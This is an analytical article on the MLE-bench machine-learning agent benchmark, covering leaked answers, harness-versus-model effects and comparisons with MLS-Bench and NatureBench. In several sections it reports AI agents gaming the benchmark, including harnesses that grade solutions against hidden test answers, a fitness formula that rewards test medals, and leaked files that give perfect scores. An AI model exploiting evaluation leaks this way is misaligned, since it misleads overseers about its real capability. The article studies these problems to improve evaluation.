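Leeroo won about 12 more medals per run than R&D-Agent, nine of them on the medium tier, but the difference does not appear in the Lite score. Some of the difference may come from running time, as Leeroo had 24 hours per competition and R&D-Agent had 12. In principle, an agent with a Lite score of 68.18% could have an overall medal rate anywhere from 20% to 91%.

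Lite scores are also less precise. With 22 competitions, one medal is worth 4.5 percentage points, and a score of 68% has a standard error of about ten points from the choice of competitions alone. *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, by a developer called warlockee (2026), reports 20 medals from a single run of an agent named Orze. But its list of results omits one Lite competition, on New York taxis, and includes a gold medal from Spaceship Titanic, which isn't part of Lite. Orze's grader awarded no medal for the taxi task, which warlockee attributes to a fault in the grader. If the taxi result stands, Orze won medals in 19 of the 22 Lite competitions, or 86.4%.

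The tiers reflect estimates of how long a human would need, so they may not rank tasks by how hard they are for an agent. In the original experiments, GPT-4o won medals in 3.2% of medium attempts and 5.6% of high ones, and o1-preview also did slightly better on the high tier. Later agents have mostly done worse on the high tier than on the medium one, and the low tier has remained by far the easiest. A good Lite score is evidence that an agent can handle routine problems, but Lite scores are a poor way to rank agents that can already do so.

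### Known flaws

The maintainers list problems with 11 of the 75 competitions. Four of the 11 contain the answers in some form, so an agent can get a perfect or nearly perfect score without solving the problem.

| Competition | Tier | What gives the answers away |
|---|---|---|
| Random Acts of Pizza (predicting which requests for a free pizza succeed) | Low | A column that can name the person who gave the pizza |
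| Kidney images | Medium | Files with the outlines that the agent is supposed to find |
| Gesture recognition | Medium | Labels left in the test recordings |
| Smartphone location | High | A log from the accurate receiver that supplied the correct positions |

At least two of these leaks happened because MLE-bench makes new test sets from training data. Kaggle's real test folder for the smartphone competition doesn't contain the receiver's log, but the training folders do, and MLE-bench's preparation program copied it along with everything else. EdanToledo, the user who reported the problem, credits an AI agent with finding it.

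An agent that exploited all four leaks could gain up to 5.3 percentage points overall, but not every agent exploits them. The agent in *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) won silver in the pizza competition with a score of 0.798 out of 1, so it evidently didn't use the leaked column.

Other faults make a task harder than it should be. Brilliantov and colleagues explain that in the molecule competition described above, the preparation program keeps the atoms' positions only for the training molecules. The agent has to predict interactions in the test molecules without seeing their shapes, and the grader ranks it against people who had that information. In a speech-recognition competition, the test set contains many more kinds of label than it should. It also doesn't separate the test speakers from the training speakers, which could make the task easier. The remaining data problems are an incomplete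 example submission in one competition and a failed file check in another.

In three low-tier competitions, the median team scored almost as well as the winner, so a tiny gain or a slightly easier test set can turn no medal into gold. Orze won gold in two of these competitions and no medal in the third, but its solutions may have been about equally good in all three. The three competitions make up 14% of a Lite score.

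The maintainers have postponed the repairs because new leaderboard results could not be compared with existing ones if the tasks changed. They ask developers to keep counting the faulty competitions in their scores. They have promised a version 2 with all the fixes in *Frontier Evals*, a separate collection of OpenAI's benchmarks. In October 2025 that collection contained PaperBench and SWE-Lancer but not MLE-bench. A year later, Brilliantov and colleagues found that the official preparation programs still had the faults, so version 2 had apparently not appeared by October 2026. OpenAI paused new leaderboard submissions in April 2026, according to warlockee.

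Brilliantov and colleagues repaired the molecule, kidney, gesture and smartphone competitions. They changed only the files that the agent receives and kept the test sets and answers the same. All four competitions are among the 30 that OpenAI used to evaluate GPT-5. Unless OpenAI made similar repairs, three leaked tasks could add up to ten percentage points to a score on that set. A medal rate on repaired tasks isn't directly comparable with one from the official leaderboard, even if both cover the same competitions.

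## How much of an MLE-bench rank belongs to the model

OpenAI's MLE-bench leaderboard on GitHub lists each entry's medal rate, harness and underlying model. The highest rate rose from 17% in October 2024, for AIDE with o1-preview, to 64% in February 2026, for Baidu's Famou-Agent 2.0 with Gemini 3 Pro. An entry from the startup Disarray reached 78%, but OpenAI marked it for leakage, a label for agents whose developers report that they used information about the hidden test answers.

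Better models explain part of the rise in the highest rates. But entrants also built more elaborate harnesses and used faster hardware, so we can't tell from those rates alone how much of the rise came from the models.

### Models that appear with several harnesses

Seven models appear in more than one entry, some of them with other models in supporting roles.

| Underlying model | Lowest entry | Highest entry | Gap in percentage points |
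|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | MLAB, 1.6% | AIDE, 8.6% | 7.0 |
| o1-preview | AIDE, 17.1% | R&D-Agent, 22.4% | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | ML-Master, 29.3% | InternAgent, 36.4% | 7.1 |
| o3 | R&D-Agent, 30.2% | AIRA-dojo, 31.6% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | R&D-Agent, 35.1% | Operand, 39.6% | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MLE-STAR-Pro-1.0, 38.7% | Famou-Agent 2.0, 59.6% | 20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Leeroo, 50.7% | Famou-Agent 2.0, 64.4% | 13.8 |

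An older or cheaper model can therefore outrank a newer one. Famou-Agent 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than three of the seven entries that used Gemini 3 Pro. So did ML-Master 2.0, which used a DeepSeek model and won medals in 56.4% of attempts. With the same 12 hours per competition, InternAgent with DeepSeek-R1 finished just ahead of R&D-Agent with GPT-5, a model released about seven months after R1.

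Baidu's three entries come closest to separating the model's effect from the harness's, because they list the same hardware and time limit. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first version of Famou-Agent scored 43.6% and version 2.0 scored 59.6%, a gain of 16 percentage points. Replacing the model in version 2.0 with Gemini 3 Pro added only about five more points. But other entrants dispute whether Baidu's agent followed the rules, and nobody outside Baidu can check what else changed between the entries.

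The four AIDE entries from 2024 show the model's effect more clearly, because OpenAI ran them itself under the same conditions. The effect was large, with o1-preview winning about twice as many medals as GPT-4o.

### What differs between entries besides the model

A GitHub user compiled details of every entry's set-up from published code, papers and the entrants' descriptions. The table gives those details for the seven entries that rely mainly on Gemini 3 Pro. "Outside knowledge" means web search or a stored collection of advice. The margins are one standard error across runs.

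| Entry | Medal rate | Hours | GPUs | Outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | 64.4% ± 1.2 | 24 | One A800 | Yes |
| MARS+ | 62.7% ± 0.8 | 24 | Two H100s | Yes, including web search |
| MLEvolve | 61.3% ± 1.3 | 12 | One H200 | Yes, stored model recommendations |
| PiEvolve | 61.3% ± 0.8 | 24 | One H100 | No |
| MARS | 56.0% ± 1.5 | 24 | One A100 | Yes |
| PiEvolve | 52.0% ± 0.8 | 12 | One H100 | No |
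| Leeroo | 50.7% ± 1.3 | 24 | One H100 | Yes, including web search |

The two PiEvolve entries show the effect of time most clearly because they use the same harness, models and GPU. Doubling the time limit raised the medal rate by 9.3 percentage points, about two-thirds of the difference between the best and worst of the seven entries. MARS+ scored 6.7 points higher than MARS, but it had a revised harness, four times as many processor cores and two faster GPUs, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

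Across the leaderboard, time limits range from 12 to 36 hours. Hardware ranges from one V100, an old GPU, to two H100s, which the GitHub user estimates have up to seven times the computing power. OpenAI recommends a set-up but only asks entrants to report any departure from it.

Outside knowledge is harder to compare. A stored list of good models for image tasks saves an agent some early experiments. A web search can do the same, but it can also find a winning solution to the competition, which the rules forbid an agent to look up. The GitHub user says some entries retrieved winning solutions this way.

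The small number of runs also limits what the order can show. With only three runs, the minimum that OpenAI asks for, the standard error is a rough estimate, so a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either way instead of the usual two. If Famou-Agent 2.0's result comes from three runs, its interval is about 64% ± 5, which includes the scores of the next five entries on the main leaderboard. Some entrants also had runs that didn't finish every competition and counted the missing results as failures, so their true rates may be higher.

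### Entries that used test scores during a run

Engineers usually set aside part of their training data as validation data and use it to choose between solutions. If a harness uses the hidden test scores instead, it can keep whatever happens to work on the test. Its medal rate then overstates how well the system would do on a new problem whose test answers are unknown.

The developer hundredwz (2026) submitted a medal rate of 62.7% for LoongFlow in *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*. LoongFlow is an open-source harness, and it ran with Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model than Gemini 3 Pro. The user AtrixTang read the code and objected that LoongFlow graded each new solution against the true answers and used the scores to choose which ones to develop further. AtrixTang called this "search efficiency over a leaked answer key" and wanted a separate leaderboard for such entries. Another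 user replied that nobody could tell whether entries without public code did the same.

An OpenAI maintainer accepted the entry on February 20, noting that entrants don't have to publish their code or full methods. OpenAI later added the leakage mark to LoongFlow and Disarray. According to Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Team Reclaimed the Top Spot*, an article favourable to Baidu, the maintainers moved such entries off the main leaderboard on March 23. The article alleges that Disarray received yes-or-no feedback from the hidden test, used external data, and achieved zero error on a GPS task. MLE-bench itself leaks answers that could also produce a perfect score on that task, and Disarray's code isn't public, so we can't tell from the score which shortcut the agent took.

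#### The charge against other entries

The GitHub user who compiled the set-ups argued that the separation was inconsistent, because at least two agents still on the main leaderboard also used test results. The more serious charge concerned Famou-Agent. Its public code contained a program that graded each solution on the hidden test and calculated

fitness = 1 / (1 + exp(−test score)) + medal bonus

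with a bonus of 1 for bronze, 2 for silver and 3 for gold. (For competitions in which lower scores are better, the program reversed the sign of the score.) The first term is always between 0 and 1, so any solution that won a medal would rank above any that didn't. A search guided by this formula would directly pursue the result that the leaderboard counts.

The Famou-Agent team had said that its agent received feedback only from a separate validation set. The GitHub user replied that the public code contained no way to calculate a validation score, and that the team had cleared the repository on March 15 without publishing a replacement. The charge is credible for the published program but weaker for the 59.6% and 64.4% entries because, as a competitor pointed out, the leaderboard linked to version 1 of the agent, not the version behind those results. Machine Heart reports that the 64.4%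 entry used neither private feedback nor external data, but offers no evidence that would settle the matter.

The other accusation concerned Leeroo, whose harness stopped a run once the grader reported a medal. Leeroo's developers disclosed this in their paper. Stopping early is a milder use of the test than LoongFlow's, because the score doesn't guide the search. But it prevents a run from replacing a medal-winning solution with a worse one, which AIDE sometimes did in the original experiments.

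The GitHub user proposed returning all entrants to one leaderboard, with columns for hardware, outside knowledge and test feedback. Only 15 of the 28 entries on the main leaderboard had a complete public implementation, so a rule based on disclosure would mostly affect developers who were open about their methods. This is a good objection, but the proposed columns would also depend on what entrants chose to reveal. The maintainers could avoid relying on disclosure by running every agent themselves, but three passes at the recommended settings could take 5,400 GPU hours per entry.

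#### The pause in submissions

A later entry shows how difficult verification had become. BenMyoung submitted *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results* for the company Dalpha, with results that would have put an agent called Cobra in first place. On AI4Code, a competition to put the parts of a programming notebook in order, Cobra scored 0.855 to 0.861, above the bronze threshold of 0.853. No other agent had scored above 0.836.

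Other users asked Dalpha to explain this, and the company published code from five competitions. One user found that the AI4Code solution matched the winning 2022 Kaggle entry in six design choices, but added that a model could have learned the approach from public training data. If it did, the medal would reflect the underlying model's memory, and the harness would deserve less credit.

Another user noticed that Cobra checked its files with a command that prints the test score and medal thresholds. Dalpha answered that its software discards this output and reports to the agent only whether the file is valid. The company didn't publish the code that runs the command, so outsiders couldn't confirm this. Nothing in the exchange shows that Cobra used test scores.

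OpenAI paused submissions on April 24, 2026, and Dalpha wrote the next day that it would update its entry once new criteria appeared. In May, warlockee stated in the Orze submission that its harness didn't expose test signals to the agent. Such a statement makes the rule explicit but doesn't prove that the harness follows it. OpenAI plans to repair the exploitable tasks, then archive the current leaderboard and replace it.

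Clear rules make some violations easier to deal with. Terminal-Bench (2025) requires every entrant to use the same time limits and supplies the command for running the test. When the company OpenBlock Labs submitted an apparent top score with altered limits, the organisers replaced it with a footnote until the company submitted a new score.

### A comparison with the model held fixed

In October 2026, Brilliantov and colleagues at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL published a controlled study of MLE-bench harnesses. Within each comparison, every system had the same model and time limit, and each ran on one A100 GPU, 12 processor cores and 144 GB of memory.

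The study used 30 competitions, nearly the same set that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Only five are from the low tier, so medal rates on this set aren't comparable with those on the official leaderboard. The study also reports percentiles, where 70 means the agent beat 70% of the human entries. The ranges in brackets below are 95% intervals, which cover variation between runs but not the choice of competitions.

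#### Letting the model run its own code

The first experiment compared two ways of using a model to produce one submission within six hours. In the chat version, the model received a task description and a data summary, and replied with a complete program. If the program crashed, the harness sent back the error message and prompted the model for a corrected program. In the agent version, the model could open the files, run code and fix errors by itself.

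This access had the largest effect in the study. It greatly improved the results of GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, two strong Chinese models, and also helped Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model from Google. Preview versions of DeepSeek V4 barely benefited, while the final versions clearly did. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the final versions had learned to work this way during additional training as coding agents. If so, part of what a harness once provided is now in the model.

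#### Four search strategies

Many harnesses decide which earlier solution the model should improve next. The researchers tested four strategies with GLM 5.2 over 24 hours:

- Chain always improves the latest solution.
- Greedy improves the solution with the best validation score.
- UCB1 balances good scores against solutions that it has rarely tried to improve.
- Best-of-N starts afresh each time and submits the solution with the best validation score.

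UCB1 picks the solution with the highest value of

priority = r / (V − 1) + 0.75 × √(ln(V + 1) / (k + 1))

where V is the number of points in the search so far, r is the solution's rank counted up from the worst, and k is the number of earlier attempts to improve it. Suppose that V is 11. A solution near the top, with a first term of 0.9 and three earlier attempts, has a priority of 1.49. A middling one, with a first term of 0.5 and no attempts, has a priority of 1.68, so UCB1 tries the middling one next.

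The researchers compared these strategies with Malena, their own minimal harness. Malena runs one agent session for the full 24 hours and prompts the agent to continue whenever it stops early. The agent decides for itself what to try. It has tools for registering submissions, checking the hardware and remaining time, and running jobs in the background.

| Strategy | Percentile of chosen submission | Percentile of best submission | Malena's lead in medal rate |
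|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 64.2 (61.2–67.1) | 71.0 | 11.9 points (5.6–18.6) |
| Chain | 64.7 (62.0–67.4) | 66.9 | 7.7 points (1.1–14.8) |
| Greedy | 66.2 (63.4–68.7) | 69.0 | 6.6 points (0.5–12.8) |
| UCB1 | 66.9 (64.3–69.4) | 70.9 | 6.6 points (0.4–12.9) |
| Malena | 69.3 (66.7–71.8) | 71.2 | Not applicable |

None of the four search strategies was significantly better than another. The largest difference was UCB1's lead of 2.7 percentile points over Best-of-N, with an interval from −1.4 to 6.6. Malena won medals in 59.4% of attempts (54.8–63.9), significantly more than any of the four strategies.

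#### Teams of agents

The next experiment added ways for several agents to work together, on 14 of the harder competitions.

| Version of Malena | Medal rate | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One session | 55.7% (48.2–62.9) | 66.5 (62.5–70.0) |
| One session that can delegate to helpers | 45.2% (38.1–54.8) | 63.6 (59.3–68.3) |
| Three parallel sessions | 52.4% (42.8–61.9) | 67.8 (64.6–70.6) |
| Three parallel sessions that can send messages | 33.3% (23.8–40.5) | 58.9 (53.5–64.1) |

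No team did significantly better than the single session, and the team whose members could send messages did much worse. But the three parallel sessions had to share one GPU, and a team with a GPU for each agent might have done better.

#### Small changes that cost medals

Adding machinery to Malena didn't help, but other details of the harness mattered. On the 29 competitions used to test the search strategies, automatic reminders of the elapsed time lowered the medal rate by 10.6 percentage points (3.7–17.9). Removing the tools for checking resources and running background jobs lowered it by 8.9 points (1.7–15.9).

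The researchers made 12 comparisons of this kind, including those with teams, and three showed a significant difference in medal rate. If none of the changes had a real effect, chance would produce fewer than one significant result on average. Two minimal harnesses that look almost identical could therefore give the same model quite different medal rates.

### Four published harnesses

Brilliantov and colleagues then tested four harnesses that other teams had published. MLEvolve makes many separate calls to a model and arranges the resulting solutions in a tree. AiScientist is an agent that records its work in files and can start sub-agents. In Arbor, a coordinator maintains a tree of ideas and other agents test them. ScienceFlow runs one or more exploratory workers. Including those with the Malena harness, the researchers tested 17 combinations of harness and model, 13 of which used a published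 harness.

| Model | Harness | Medal rate | Percentile | Medal rate if the best submission counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Malena | 60.0% (55.6–64.4) | 72.8 (70.8–74.8) | 65.6% |
| Kimi K3 | Arbor | 60.0% (56.7–63.3) | 68.5 (66.6–70.1) | 61.1% |
| Kimi K3 | AiScientist | 52.2% (46.7–57.8) | 64.2 (61.3–67.1) | 53.3% |
| Kimi K3 | MLEvolve | 50.0% (46.7–54.4) | 63.9 (62.0–65.7) | 63.3% |
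| GLM 5.2 | Malena | 62.5% (58.3–66.7) | 69.7 (67.4–72.2) | 65.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | AiScientist | 47.1% (42.3–52.2) | 61.4 (58.8–63.8) | 49.9% |
| GLM 5.2 | Arbor | 45.8% (41.7–50.0) | 59.3 (56.4–62.1) | 47.5% |
| GLM 5.2 | MLEvolve | 39.2% (35.0–42.5) | 54.3 (52.0–56.6) | 50.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | ScienceFlow | 24.4% (18.9–30.0) | 47.6 (44.5–50.4) | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Arbor | 50.0% (45.6–54.4) | 61.2 (57.9–64.5) | 51.1% |
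| DeepSeek V4 Flash | AiScientist | 45.6% (40.0–51.1) | 59.1 (55.3–63.0) | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Malena | 44.4% (37.8–51.1) | 58.5 (54.3–62.4) | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | ScienceFlow | 34.4% (28.9–40.0) | 50.0 (46.6–53.4) | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | MLEvolve | 26.7% (21.1–32.2) | 42.5 (38.7–46.4) | 40.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | MLEvolve | 22.2% (17.8–26.7) | 42.9 (40.2–45.4) | 31.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | AiScientist | 20.0% (15.6–24.4) | 33.0 (29.6–36.5) | 23.3% |
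| Gemma 4 31B | Malena | 17.8% (14.4–21.1) | 32.4 (29.3–35.6) | 22.2% |

No published harness had a significantly higher medal rate than Malena with any model, and Malena's rate was significantly higher in seven of the 13 comparisons. The researchers conclude that elaborate harnesses offer little to a model that already works well as an agent. A smaller test on another benchmark, NatureBench, gave a similar result.

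The evidence is strongest for GLM 5.2. With that model, Malena had a higher medal rate than AiScientist in 12 competitions and a lower rate in one. If the two were equally good, a split that uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. With Kimi K3, Malena beat MLEvolve in seven competitions and lost in two, which would happen by chance about 18% of the time. Malena's lead with Kimi K3 is significant for these 30 competitions but might not hold on another 30.

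#### The weaker model

Gemma 4 31B is the exception to the pattern. Gemma's percentile was 10.5 points higher with MLEvolve than with Malena (6.4–14.7), but the difference in medal rate, 4.4 percentage points, wasn't significant. If each run's best submission had counted, MLEvolve would have led 31.1% to 22.2%. A plausible explanation is that Gemma is less able to plan 24 hours of work, so it benefits when the harness decides what to do next.

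Gemma also has a smaller context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It holds about 256,000 tokens (word fragments), while GLM 5.2's holds a million. The researchers tested whether this matters by limiting GLM to 64,000 tokens on ten competitions, which forced the harness to summarise the session repeatedly. GLM's medal rate fell from 57.5% (42.2–71.5) to 50.0% (35.2–64.8), but the intervals are too wide to show whether a small context window causes the difficulty.

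#### Whether the comparison was fair

The researchers who ran the study developed Malena themselves, using GLM 5.2 and almost the same competitions. Malena's largest lead over Arbor was also with GLM 5.2, at 16.7 percentage points. The two tied with Kimi K3, and Malena was 5.6 points behind with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a difference that wasn't significant. One would expect this pattern if Malena's design happened to suit GLM.

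To treat the other harnesses more fairly, the researchers repaired faults that stopped MLEvolve and ScienceFlow from working with GLM 5.2, and they tried other settings for three of the four. With DeepSeek V4 Flash on a set of ten competitions, MLEvolve won no medals at maximum reasoning effort but won them in 25.0% of attempts (10.0–30.0) at medium effort. The shorter reasoning let it try about 63 solutions per run instead of 19. The study uses medium effort for DeepSeek, but MLEvolve ran at maximum effort with the other three models, so its results with them may be too low.

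Malena and AiScientist also differed in cost when given equal time. With GLM 5.2, model use cost about $12 per run for Malena and about $2 for AiScientist, because Malena's single session kept resending its growing history. Renting the GPU for 24 hours costs $24 to $85, so the difference is less important but not negligible.

### When a run submits the wrong solution

A run can find a medal-winning solution and then submit a different one. In the experiment with search strategies, this lowered Best-of-N's result by 6.8 percentile points but Malena's by only 1.9. Malena's agent could test all its solutions on the same validation data. In Best-of-N, each attempt split the data in its own way, so the scores the harness compared weren't on a common scale.

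Brilliantov and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and another of their experiments fits it. With a 12-hour limit, the gap fell from 5.4 to 2.0 points when independent attempts began from a shared validation set-up. But the best solutions also fell from the 68th to the 63rd percentile, so the final choice was no better.

Poor choice of which solution to submit explains much of MLEvolve's lower medal rate with Kimi K3. MLEvolve trailed Malena by ten percentage points, but would have trailed by only 2.3 if each run's best submission had counted, so its search found medal-winning solutions nearly as often. With GLM 5.2, it would still have trailed by 15 points on that measure, so its search found fewer good solutions than Malena did.

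These results also indicate how much an entrant could gain on the official leaderboard by looking at test scores. If MLEvolve used the scores only to choose its final submission, its medal rate would rise by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model. For comparison, the seven Gemini 3 Pro entries span about 14 points. AiScientist would gain less than four points with any model, so an undisclosed look at the test scores would help some entrants far more than others. Using the scores to guide the search, as LoongFlow did, could add more.

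### Ranking systems and ranking models

Medal rates from the controlled study give a rough answer to how much of a result belongs to the model. Malena, AiScientist and MLEvolve ran with all four models, which makes 12 medal rates. The variation due to the model is

model's share = 3 × Σ(model's average − overall average)² / Σ(medal rate − overall average)²

where the first sum covers the four models, the second covers all 12 medal rates, and the 3 is the number of harnesses. The model accounts for about 78% of the variation and the harness, by the equivalent formula, for about 10%. The rest comes from luck and from particular pairs that work unusually well or badly together.

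Excluding Gemma, the weakest model, lowers the model share to about 39% and raises the harness share to 47%. The models behind the top entries on the official leaderboard are also fairly close in ability, so this second calculation is probably the better guide to the order of those entries. But it uses only nine medal rates and doesn't account for the differences in hardware, time and rules that affect the public entries.

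Earlier research attributed more of an agent's performance to the harness. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Miller and colleagues (2025) treated an agent as a search through possible solutions and varied both the search policy and the operators (the instructions for changing a solution). They found that matching the two well improved results on MLE-bench. In the original experiments by Chan and colleagues, GPT-4o also did better with AIDE's fixed search than with OpenHands, which left more of the decisions to the model.

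These findings are compatible with the newer study. Toledo and colleagues tested harnesses that called a model through a chat interface, so the harness had to run the code and decide what to do next. GPT-4o was also a much weaker agent than GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3, and Gemma's results suggest that weaker models still benefit from a harness that guides them. A harness that helped in 2024 may therefore not help a 2026 model, and may even make it perform worse.

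Machine Heart nevertheless attributes Famou-Agent 2.0's success to its harness, especially its parallel search, long-term memory and efficient infrastructure. These may well have helped, but the article reports no test in which Baidu removed one of them and kept everything else the same. The official leaderboard doesn't show the effect of each part either, because it ranks whole systems. Its rankings are useful to someone who wants to run one of those systems on similar hardware, provided that the system didn't use the test scores.

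A fixed minimal harness makes for a cleaner comparison because every model gets the same tools, hardware and time, but any harness still favors some models over others. GLM 5.2's medal rate was 18 percentage points higher than DeepSeek V4 Flash's in Malena, but four points lower in Arbor. It was also ten points lower in ScienceFlow, though ScienceFlow used different worker settings for the two models. Among the three stronger models, GLM came first in Malena and last in Arbor. Running each model in two or three harnesses and publishing every result would show whether a lead comes from the model or depends on the harness.

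## Whether MLE-bench medals indicate ability at machine-learning research

People often treat rising medal rates as a sign that AI systems are getting closer to doing AI research themselves. They argue that a medal shows an agent can build an accurate predictive model for a problem someone else has defined. If that success comes from the underlying model, and not from the harness or a leaked answer, the same model should be able to do similar engineering inside an AI company. Much of AI research is engineering, so a company with many such agents could improve its next models faster.

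The last step, inferring research ability from success in Kaggle competitions, is the weakest because a competition supplies the question, the data and the measure of success. A researcher has to choose a question worth months of work, may have to invent a method, and then has to judge whether a good result would hold in other settings.

Two other benchmarks come closer to research than MLE-bench does. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can invent machine-learning methods, and *NatureBench* (2026) tests whether they can beat the results of published scientific papers.

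| | MLE-bench | MLS-Bench | NatureBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 75 | 140 | 90 |
| Source of the problems | Kaggle competitions | Machine-learning research | Papers in Nature-family journals |
| What the agent submits | Predictions | A new version of one component | Predictions or other outputs |
| What it has to beat | Human Kaggle teams | The best human methods that the researchers could reproduce | The paper's own result |
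| Who chooses the question and the metric | Organisers | Organisers | Organisers |

The last row is the same for all three, so none of them tests whether an agent can find a good question.

### What agents do to win medals

Brilliantov and colleagues examined how Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 worked on MLE-bench. In the minimal Malena harness, the agents typically built one general solution and spent the rest of the 24 hours adjusting it. The researchers compare this to a search over hyperparameters, the settings an engineer chooses before training a model, except that the agents varied pieces of code instead of numbers. Late in a run, the agents mostly combined several models and used tricks from the Kaggle community, such as pseudo-labelling, in which a model's predictions on unlabelled data become additional training data.

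In Malena, the agents went beyond standard recipes and kept trying techniques that were rare in other runs. But the researchers measured rarity against other agents' work on the same competition, so a rare technique could still be well known to people.

Research involves this kind of patient adjustment, but Kaggle rewards it even when the gain is tiny and the method would fail on any other dataset. A new training method is useful to an AI company only if it works on models and data that its inventor hasn't tried.

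### Whether agents can invent methods that work elsewhere

Each MLS-Bench task lets the agent edit only one component of a machine-learning system, such as a training objective or an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training). Lyu and colleagues made the editable part just large enough to implement every established strong method for the problem, then checked that those methods reproduced their published performance. They also limited the size of the submitted model, because a larger model can score better without any new idea.

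A method has to work in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. For measures with no theoretical maximum, the score is equivalent to

score = 100 × (3^t − 1) / (3^t + 1)

where t is the agent's improvement over the worst human method, divided by the best human method's improvement over the worst. Matching the best method makes t equal to 1 and gives a score of 50. Doubling its improvement gives 80. Measures with a maximum use another curve that also gives 50 for matching the best method.

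The task score is the geometric mean of a method's scores across settings, so failing in one setting lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. Scores of 60, 60 and 10 have an ordinary average of 43 but a geometric mean of 33.

In the main experiment, published in May 2026, agents had 20 actions and could test their methods up to three times.

| Model | First test | Final submission | Areas in which it beat the best human methods |
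|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 | 2 of 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 | 3 of 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 | 1 of 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 | 0 of 12 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 | 0 of 12 |

The best human methods averaged 42.6, rather than 50, because different methods win on different measures. The agents had the complete code of the human methods, so copying the best one would have scored about 42.6. The new methods they tried were usually worse than the ones they started from.

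This standard is hard to meet because the human methods were selected from years of work by many people. A researcher limited to 20 actions and three tests would probably often fail to beat them too. The limits are also much tighter than MLE-bench's 24 hours, and newer models have since replaced all five that were tested. The results are better evidence that winning medals and inventing methods are different tasks than they are of how well today's best agents can invent methods.

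#### Tuning compared with invention

Lyu and colleagues compared the two skills directly by giving agents the same problems with a different prompt, which called for engineering improvements instead of a new method. Three of the five models did better with the engineering prompt, especially after several rounds. The two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did about equally well with both.

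According to the paper's abstract, tuning is generally easier for agents than invention, but this experiment supports that mainly for the weaker models. A check of the submitted code is consistent with this. Agents tended to score higher when their code resembled a strong human method, and the link was statistically significant within each of the three weakest models but not within the two strongest.

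Experts who read the submissions still found few new ideas from any model. Most agents recombined parts of the human methods and presented the result as new. When agents proposed something original, they seldom explained why it should help.

#### Choosing experiments

Research also involves deciding what to test when computing power is scarce. For five tasks on training language models, Lyu and colleagues replaced two of the three full-scale tests with a budget that agents could divide as they liked. They measured the cost of an experiment as

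cost = number of parameters × number of training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model. A full test used 345 million parameters. With the same amount of text, a model of 51 million parameters costs about 15% as much, so the two full tests would pay for about 13 small ones. An agent could screen many ideas cheaply and save the final test for the best.

Four of the five models did worse with this freedom, including Claude Opus 4.6, which used much of its budget. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its budget. Five tasks are a small sample, but the result suggests that the agents had relied on the fixed schedule for some of their planning.

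Longer searches had a different problem, which appeared when the researchers hid one of the three settings. An evolutionary search and a method that retrained the model during the task both kept or raised scores in the visible settings, but performance in the hidden one fell. In the ordinary experiment, most models' improvements did carry over to a setting unlike the others. Optimising hard against a known score is therefore riskier than a few rounds of revision. MLE-bench tests each solution on one dataset, so it wouldn't show whether a method transfers to others.

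### Whether agents can beat published results

NatureBench, from June 2026, has 90 tasks from the natural sciences. Its creators built them from a pool of about 5,500 papers published in ten journals between 2022 and 2025. For each task, the agent gets the source paper's data and a description of the problem, but nothing that reveals the paper's identity or method, and it has no web search. The agent counts as surpassing the paper if it beats the published score by a relative margin of more than 0.1.

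Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, did this on 17.8% of tasks (16 of 90) and at least matched the paper on 47.8% (43 of 90). In an analysis of 900 runs by ten agents, 45.5% of the valid successes came from converting the scientific problem into a familiar prediction problem. Of the failures, 45.1% came from choosing the wrong method and 24.4% from too little computing time, while misunderstanding the task was seldom the main cause.

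These successes are good evidence that the skills behind MLE-bench medals are useful in science, since Kaggle competitors also turn problems into prediction tasks. *NatureBench* contrasts this with scientific invention, perhaps too sharply, because applying a known method to a new field is a common and useful kind of research. But success at this doesn't show that an agent can find a method when no familiar one fits.

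#### The same systems on both benchmarks

Brilliantov and colleagues ran two models in three harnesses on 40 NatureBench tasks, so the results can be compared with the same systems' medal rates on 30 MLE-bench competitions. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Model | Harness | MLE-bench medal rate | Surpassed the paper on NatureBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | Malena | 62.5% | 21.7% (15.0–27.5) |
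| Kimi K3 | Malena | 60.0% | 26.7% (20.0–32.5) |
| Kimi K3 | AiScientist | 52.2% | 27.1% (20.0–35.0) |
| Kimi K3 | MLEvolve | 50.0% | 11.7% (7.5–15.0) |
| GLM 5.2 | AiScientist | 47.1% | 17.5% (12.5–22.5) |
| GLM 5.2 | MLEvolve | 39.2% | 10.8% (7.5–15.0) |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.71. With six independent systems, it would have to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and these six are not independent because they share two models and three harnesses. The clearest mismatch is between AiScientist and MLEvolve with Kimi K3. Their medal rates were two percentage points apart, but AiScientist surpassed more than twice as many papers.

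NatureBench's rules may explain part of that gap. Agents can check their real test score as often as they like, and the best score counts. (OpenAI moved some entries off the main MLE-bench leaderboard for using the test score this way.) AiScientist typically checked 18 times per run and MLEvolve eight, so AiScientist had more chances of a high score.

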